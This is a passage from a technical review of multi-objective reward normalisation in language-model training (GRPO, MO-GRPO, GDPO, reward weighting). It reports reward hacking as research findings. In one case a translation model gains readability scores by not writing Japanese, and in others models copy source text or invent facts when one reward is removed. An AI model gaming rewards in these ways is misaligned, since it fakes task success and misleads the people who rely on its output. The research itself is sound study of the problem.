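| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantages computed separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.09 | 2 |
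| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

When the program normalises the sum of the rewards, training makes the accurate translation A less likely and the inaccurate but readable D more likely, because accuracy varies too little to affect the sum much. If the program normalises each reward before adding them, a one-point gain in accuracy counts as much as a ten-point gain in readability, so A and D tie.

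Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general result. If the components are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between component $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. In the example, this is about 0.10 for accuracy and 0.995 for readability. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately, which makes the correlation $1/\sqrt{K}$ for each of $K$ uncorrelated components, or 0.71 for both here.

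The MO-GRPO paper trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, the model learned to get high readability scores by not writing Japanese. One of its translations was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the GRPO model to the original model in 36% of comparisons, and the MO-GRPO model to the original in 69%.

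Scaling the rewards correctly seems to matter more than the exact method. When Ichihara and colleagues instead rescaled the rewards once, using averages and variances from earlier translation data, the model didn't hack the reward either. But normalising within each group can magnify trivial differences. If the four translations' accuracy scores differed only in the third decimal place, dividing by their tiny standard deviation would still give accuracy as much influence as readability.

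In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same separate normalisation and then rescale the combined advantages over the whole training batch. They were concerned that GRPO loses information. Suppose a model writes two responses, each of which can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one point or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both.

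GDPO improved a small Qwen model's accuracy at calling software tools from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its rate of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. On mathematics, the researchers rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, before this training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

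Other groups have since adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train one that improves image prompts. For vision-language models, *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) bounds how much a model can lose when training handles each reward separately. The loss is small if the components are nearly independent, as accuracy and format probably are, according to the paper. Helpfulness and length are less favourable because they are correlated.

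### Do the weights change behaviour as intended?

The effect of a weight depends on its component's scale, so normalising each component separately should make the weights easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They wanted the model to prioritise correctness, even if it sometimes exceeded the length limit.

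Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the model's behaviour. The share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and it didn't always rise when the weight fell. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. According to the researchers, keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learns to do it at almost any weight.

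Normalisation may contribute to this in GDPO. Suppose 15 of 16 answers meet the length limit and one doesn't. The long answer's length reward is nearly four standard deviations below the group's average. If half the answers are correct, a wrong answer's correctness reward is one standard deviation below average. Even if the length reward has a weight of 0.5, the penalty for being too long is almost twice the penalty for being wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO was just as insensitive to the weight.

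Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than changing its weight. The table shows the total reward with both weights at 1.

| Answer | Ordinary length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With the new rule, a short wrong answer no longer earns as much as a long correct one. GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but its share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as intended. However, the new length reward also depends on correctness, so raising its weight also increases the reward for being correct.

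Wu and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight on the relevance reward. They found that changing a weight can have several effects besides the intended one.

| Relevance weight | Relevant phrases | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

The reward models produced these figures, but the researchers saw the same pattern in 24 of 30 examples they checked by hand. A higher weight on relevance made the answers more relevant, but also shorter, less complete and less factually accurate, probably because the relevance model penalised background material from the passages.

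### Do separate rewards prevent reward hacking?

When a model is trained with several rewards, each one can prevent it from exploiting the others. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages, its answers became about 75% longer, and its completeness score almost tripled. When they removed the factuality reward, the model answered without consulting the passages and made up many facts.

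This works only if the components have different weaknesses. Most of ArmoRM's components gave higher scores to verbose responses before correction, so adding them together would have reinforced the bias. A correction can also stop working during training because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the relationship between reward and length can keep changing as the model's responses change. The near-zero correlations for the quality head and for ArmoRM's corrected components were measured on fixed datasets, so they may not hold once a language model trains on those scores and starts to write different responses.

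Each additional reward also gives the model something else to exploit. The readability scorer in the translation experiment had a flaw that nobody would have noticed in ordinary Japanese text. Normalising the rewards separately reduced the incentive to exploit the flaw but didn't fix it. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the GRPO figure fell to 1.2%. The judge then preferred the GRPO model to the original in 71.5% of comparisons and the MO-GRPO model in 74.0%. Fixing the faulty component therefore removed most of the difference between the methods.

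A method can also avoid reward hacking without improving the model. In another test, the researchers combined a general reward model that favours long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the general score and lowered the length score, while MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. The researchers consider this the right result when two rewards conflict, but a model that had learned nothing would also have scored about the same.

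A reward model can also be trained to remove unwanted information before it calculates a score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the model's features into a part that should determine the reward and a part for attributes such as length and flattery. An extra head is trained to predict the reward from the second part, while the features are trained to prevent it from doing so. Language models trained with this reward model did better on mathematics and dialogue than those trained with existing methods.

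Wu's, Ichihara's and Liu's teams trained language models with two or three rewards each. Their experiments don't show what would happen with a rubric of 20 separately scored items. The items might restrain one another, or the model might learn to satisfy the easiest ones, as happened with length.

### New prompts

Mao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that splitting the reward can help with unfamiliar prompts. On RewardBench, whose prompts differ from the training data, their method raised the average accuracy of a Llama-based reward model from 72% to 82% and that of a Mistral-based one from 66% to 75%.

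The improved reward model also led to better answers from language models. In one test, a language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, the chosen answers won 44.7% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, up from 35.8% with an ordinary reward model. When the researchers instead used the reward model to choose examples for training the language model, the language model's win rate rose from 30.5% to 40.6%. However, RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial training examples, reached 39.5% without splitting the score. Both methods make the reward model's score depend more on the prompt, which may matter more than the split itself.

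In all these tests, the reward model used its total score. The split only determined which examples it learned from, so the results don't show whether a prompt-related component would work as a reward on its own.

The other gains on new prompts come from tasks close to the training tasks. Liu and colleagues trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on others, and Ichihara's team tested on translations from a later year. Luo and colleagues used benchmarks that were not used to train their heads, but fitted the weights to examples of the same quality they then tested. None of these teams tested whether weights set on one kind of task have the same effect on another, such as whether a weight chosen to shorten mathematical answers would also shorten medical advice without making it less accurate.
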